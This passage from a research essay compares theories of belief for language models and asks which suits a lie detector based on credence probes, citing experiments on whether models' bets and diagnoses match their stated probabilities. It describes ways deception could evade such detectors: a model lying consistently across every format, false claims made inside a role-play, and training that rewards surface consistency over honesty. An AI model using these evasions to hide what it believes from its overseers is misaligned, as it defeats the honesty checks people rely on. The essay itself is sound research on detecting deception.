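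### Credence alone

A credence probe avoids these problems, because researchers can test whether the model's credences obey the axioms of probability without requiring it to settle every question. There is also good evidence that credences can describe what models do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested models on three kinds of uncertain question: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

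Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases for each kind of question and asked models for 16 outputs per case, including probabilities, ratings, decisions and bets. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

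This method would not catch a consistent liar. If a model gave the same false impression in all 16 formats, the inferred belief would match its lies. The measure of credence that Hofweber and colleagues propose has the same limitation, as they acknowledge. They ask a model whether a statement is true and compare the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing:

credence = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

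If a model gives a total probability of 0.5 to answers like "yes" and "sure", 0.2 to answers like "no", and the rest to evasive replies, its credence is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. But if lying means asserting something contrary to what one believes, a lie detector needs evidence of belief that does not come from the model's answers.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that such measures work, even for honest models. If a model assigns 70% probability to "yes" and 12% to "probably", it is unclear how to combine them into one credence. Rewording the question can also change the result.

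Counting how often a model gives each answer has a different problem, because the counts depend on temperature, a setting the user chooses. Lower temperatures make the more likely answers even more frequent. A model that gives two answers 70% and 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 would give them about 84% and 16% of the time at 0.5. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and sampling from all possible tokens, but they say nobody has explained why the resulting frequencies should match credences.

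They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean this literally, as a claim about mental states that help explain behavior. They think models plausibly have such states but consider the evidence inconclusive. A probe that predicts truth might be detecting something other than belief, such as a desire whose strength happens to correlate with truth. Even if it detects a belief, that belief may not come in degrees.

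### What binary belief adds

Binary belief may also play roles that credence cannot. Littlejohn connected it with grief, but its role in reasoning is more relevant to language models. Someone who has settled a question can use the answer as a premise without tracking its probability.

If a model settles questions in this way, a probe that reads only credences could mispredict its reasoning, because small changes in confidence would not affect that reasoning until the model reopened the question. Researchers could test this by lowering a model's confidence in a premise from 97% to 93% and checking whether it relies on the premise any less.

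*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) offers some related evidence from agents in simple grid worlds described in text. As the agents reasoned, their decisions sharpened around a point of commitment, and they reported less uncertainty near that point. Individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in the agents' preferred actions. This commitment resembles settling a question, but the agents may have been committing to an action rather than forming a belief.

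A defender of credence can reply that binary verdicts are useful to people, whether or not the model makes them. A lie detector could report that a model had a credence of 0.03 in its output and leave the user to decide whether that was a lie.

### A threshold set by the use

Combining credence with a threshold makes that decision explicit. The threshold can depend on what is at stake, as in Kyburg's account of acceptance. Suppose a medical assistant outputs the statement that a drug is safe for a patient, but its credence in that statement is only 0.6. It does not believe that the drug is dangerous, but the patient would want to know that it is unsure. A detector for medical advice should therefore flag statements in which the model lacks high confidence, not just those it believes to be false. For a guess about the winner of a football match, a credence of 0.6 may be enough.

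This threshold concerns how confident the model is. A detector's design must separately allow for errors in measuring the model. Setting a strict threshold for medical advice, for example, does not make an unreliable probe more accurate.

Smolin and Wilder found that capable models themselves come close to acting on thresholds. They modelled a yes-or-no decision as

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z)

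where z is the inferred degree of belief, α and β are constants for that decision, and the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Together, α and β set the threshold, and a larger β makes the switch at the threshold sharper. With a threshold of 0.75 and β = 1, a model with a degree of belief of 0.9 would act 75% of the time. With β = 5, it would act 99.6% of the time. More capable models had sharper switches.

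They also set the threshold in three ways. They told models to act if the probability was above one third, told them that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered them an equivalent bet. For capable models, patterns learned from two of these framings predicted decisions in the third. The same degree of belief therefore seems to guide choices at different thresholds, as this theory requires.

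This weakens Goldstein's objection to calling internal representations beliefs. He argues that beliefs cause actions by combining with desires, whereas a language model's representations only help it select a probable output. If a model's choices respond to changes in both probability and cost, it behaves as if it combined them, although the experiment does not show that it combines them internally.

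*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) draws its evidence from inside the models. In Gemma, the difference in strength between two competing beliefs correlated with the model's scores for two possible actions, at 0.44 for one and −0.36 for the other. In a Llama model, an instruction to prioritize the user seemed to lower the strength at which the model acted on one of the beliefs.

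The strongest objection is that a threshold chosen by the user is not a fact about the model. A detector's verdict could change because someone chose 0.99 instead of 0.95, even though the model stayed the same. This is acceptable for lie detection as long as the detector also reports the credence. But researchers who want to know what the model itself treats as settled have to measure the model's own threshold.

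### Whether credences explain choices

A credence threshold is useful only if the credences help explain what the model does. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found that credences often did not. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probabilities of future events, then had them bet on the same events at market prices. A model that gives an event a probability of 60% should bet on it if the market price implies 45%. The models bet on the side that matched their stated or measured beliefs at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against those beliefs more than half the time.

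The stronger models bet correctly on a fair coin, so they understood the task. Their bets also mostly agreed with one another under two different instructions about risk. A faulty readout could explain the inconsistency. In one version, the researchers read the belief from a single "T" or "F" token, while the betting prompt told the model to form its own estimate and allowed it to reason. Pal and colleagues accept that poor ways of extracting confidence may have caused some of the inconsistency.

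Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used a test that does not assume the model wants to win money. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about the condition, the diagnosis should add no information. Suppose a model gave each patient in a group a 30% chance of heart disease, and those it diagnosed with the disease turned out to have it more often than the others. The model must then have used information that the 30% left out.

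Yamin and colleagues found such extra information, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. The researchers also tested whether choices shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose, and GPT-5 with extended reasoning showed no significant violations in one set of experiments. However, models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities better were not consistently better at obeying the laws of probability. Coherence and fit with decisions are therefore separate criteria, and a probe can do well on one without doing well on the other.

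Their test could also help detect lies, because it can show that a model has information its statements leave out. But like the 16 outputs in Smolin and Wilder's study, the test depends on behavior, so it could miss a lie if the model's decisions hid that information as well as its statements did.

A probe might avoid this, but information inside a model does not always affect what the model does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports that some agents had the information they needed but failed in how they turned it into action. Editing the agents' activations also gave the researchers only limited control over the action. A probe could therefore read a belief correctly and still fail to predict the agent's next action.

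### Stable belief

Stability theory keeps closure without requiring certainty, so it avoids what *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) describes as a substantial drawback of using a fixed threshold. The theory could also help predict what a model will keep believing during a conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that it may be reasonable to require some beliefs to survive new information within a conversation, but they do not include this in their criteria.

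Researchers could test stability by giving a model new information. If they tell the honest lottery model that either ticket 12 or ticket 37 will win, its credence that ticket 37 will lose should fall from 0.99 to 0.5. The same information should make the model that was 97% sure ticket 37 would win almost certain of it. The test therefore distinguishes two models that made the same statements.

But an irrelevant question can remove a stable belief, as in Staffel's coin example. Suppose the model that is 97% sure that ticket 37 will win also has to consider which of 37 numbers will come up on an unrelated roulette wheel. The probability that ticket 37 will win and a particular number will come up is 0.97/37, or about 0.026. That is less than the 0.03 probability that another ticket will win, so the belief that ticket 37 will win is no longer stable. A detector based on stable belief could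 then miss a lie about the ticket because the prompt also mentioned roulette.

Current models may also update too poorly for the test to work. Pal and colleagues gave models some of a patient's measurements, asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. Most models' second estimates predicted the diagnosis less accurately than their first. So if a belief disappears after new information, the model might only have handled the information badly.

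### Belief relative to a context

A model may not have a single set of beliefs. Wilder asks whether beliefs belong to the base model, to the model with a particular system prompt, or to the model with an entire conversation. Goldstein distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which exists only during one conversation. This distinction is useful because the values from Lampinen and colleagues' probe changed with the role a model was playing.

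Smolin and Wilder let a model begin its reasoning, branched it into separate copies, and compared the copies' beliefs. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully as the model reasoned. A lie detector should therefore read a belief close to the moment the model makes the statement, since an earlier reading could make a change of mind look like a lie.

However, measuring belief only relative to context can hide deception. If a prompt tells a model to play a salesman who sincerely believes in a worthless product, the model's false claims match the role's beliefs, so a detector that considered only those beliefs would find no lies. To detect this kind of deception, researchers also need to read the model's belief in a neutral context. They would still have to work out whether a difference between the two readings came from new information or from the role. Role-play also makes uniformity harder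 to achieve, because a method that works for one role may fail for another.

Requiring consistency within a conversation would not solve the problem. Goldstein observes that a model can avoid incoherence by adjusting its later answers to fit its earlier ones. In the lottery, a model that had said each of the first 99 tickets will lose, and treated those answers as settled, would have to say that ticket 100 will win. Its statements would be consistent, but its credence in the last one was only 0.01 before the conversation. Training an honest model to satisfy a detector that penalizes inconsistency could therefore make the model less honest.

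### Choosing a theory for the purpose

The theories ask for different things, and each suits some purposes better than others.

| Theory | What researchers can test | What the model has to represent | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed belief | Whether it believes the conjunctions of its beliefs | Which possibilities it has ruled out | Predicting conclusions from several beliefs |
| Credence alone | The axioms of probability | A degree of confidence in each statement | Forecasts and comparisons of risk |
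| Credence with a threshold | The axioms, and whether choices switch at the expected point | Degrees of confidence, and costs if the threshold is its own | Lie detection and decisions with known stakes |
| Stable belief | Whether a belief survives compatible information | Degrees of confidence and a list of possibilities | Predicting which beliefs will last |
| Belief relative to a context | Coherence within one context | A separate state for each role or conversation | Studying roles and changes of mind |

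For lie detection, credence with a threshold works best. It correctly classifies the honest lottery model as honest and all three deceptive models as deceptive, including the one that said Ben would not win. It does not require the model to be certain of anything, and an unrelated roulette wheel does not change the results.

Researchers would still have to choose a context and show that the model uses what the probe reads. They could report, for example, that a model had a credence of 0.03 in a statement just before making it and 0.02 in a neutral context. Someone checking medical advice and someone checking a casual guess could then apply different thresholds to the same credence.
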